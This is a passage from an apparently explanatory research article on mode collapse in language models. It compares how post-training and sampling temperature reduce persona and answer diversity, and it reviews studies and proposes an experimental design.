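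*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models for the kind of author each story implied. It found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write from different perspectives. OpenAI had changed several things between versions, so the study can't attribute the decline to a particular training step.

One reply to Janus proposed that fine-tuning acts like scaling up the network's raw scores, or logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant c is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/c. Suppose a base model gives one food a probability of 0.30 and nine others 0.078 each. Scaling the logits by about 3.3 raises the favourite to 0.90. If the account is right, sampling the fine-tuned model at T = 3.3 would restore the base model's distribution exactly. It would produce no more nonsense than the base model does,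 because the scaling had also suppressed the nonsense tokens.

If post-training instead taught the model to prefer a certain food or character, no temperature would undo it, because the order of the options would differ from the base model's and the temperature that restored variety in one place would be too high or too low in another. G. and Lindsey found very low entropy in chat and much higher entropy on web text, which rules out a single constant for all text. A constant could still hold within chat, but testing this would require the base model's probabilities for the same conversations.

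Some alternatives survive post-training. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) made reasoning models think in one of 15 languages but give the final answer in English. They drew 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions at temperature 0.6. When Qwen3-8B thought in English, about 4.3 of the 15 answers were distinct. The average for the other languages was 5.4, and Hebrew reached 6.2. Ratings of answer quality fell by only about one point out of 100. Languages whose internal representations were further from those of English tended to produce more varied answers.

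Taking one answer from each language increased variety further. It also covered a broader range of cultural knowledge and values than sampling in English at a high temperature. The network could therefore still produce some of the variety that seemed to be missing, and changing the context brought it out better than changing the temperature did. Xu and Zhang measured distinct answers and values, so it isn't clear how many of the additions represent new personas.

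### Separating the sampler from the training

To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers would need to sample a base model and its post-trained version at the same set of temperatures. Testing only one model, or only one temperature, can't show how the two effects combine. As an illustration, suppose a minority persona has 40 percent of a base model's texts and 2 percent of the post-trained model's. If each token carries only weak evidence about the speaker, the formula 3w² − 2w³ gives its shares at T = 0.5:

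| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 35% |
| Post-trained model | 2% | 0.12% |

Post-training alone reduces the share of minority texts from 40 to 2 percent, which is nearly the whole loss between the first cell and the last. Lowering the temperature of the post-trained model then removes 94 percent of the remaining minority texts. The loss has no fixed split between the two causes, because lowering the temperature removes the largest fraction of the share from the rarest personas.

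The comparison should also cover how personas vary within each text. Suppose a collection of texts has 20 passages each, and 60 percent of all passages read like the forecaster and 40 percent like the poet. These totals could arise with lock-in, where each text has a single speaker, or without it, where each passage has a speaker drawn at random. The two cases differ in how much the share of forecaster passages varies from text to text. With single speakers, the share is always 0 or 1, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With random passages, it stays close to 0.6, and its variance is 0.24 / 20 = 0.012.

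If low temperature locks in a persona, each text should settle on its speaker sooner than at temperature 1, and the collection should contain fewer uncommon speakers. Post-training that favours one character would make the collection narrow at every temperature, from the first token on. If high temperature merely caused more errors, the texts would differ more from each other, but their unusual features would not persist within a text or recur together in others.

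Xiao and colleagues made a related comparison by having each persona profile introduce itself three times at temperature 0.9. They calculated how much of the variation in features such as pronouns, hedging and emotional words came from differences between profiles. For Qwen3-4B it was 51 percent, though its introductions followed a rigid template. For MiniMax-M2-Her it was 17 percent, so most of its apparent variety was chance variation between attempts by the same profile.

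None of the studies combines all the parts of the design:

| Study | Base model against its post-trained version | Several temperatures | Speaker tracked within a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Prestes | No | Yes | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Verine and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| G. and Lindsey, topic choice | Yes | No | No |

Only one study in the table includes a base model, and it used a single temperature. The studies that used several temperatures either started from models that training had already narrowed or compared training methods on tasks without personas. The models are also small by current standards, nearly all with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Xiao and colleagues found that collapse persisted in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and that the larger models exaggerated personality traits more.
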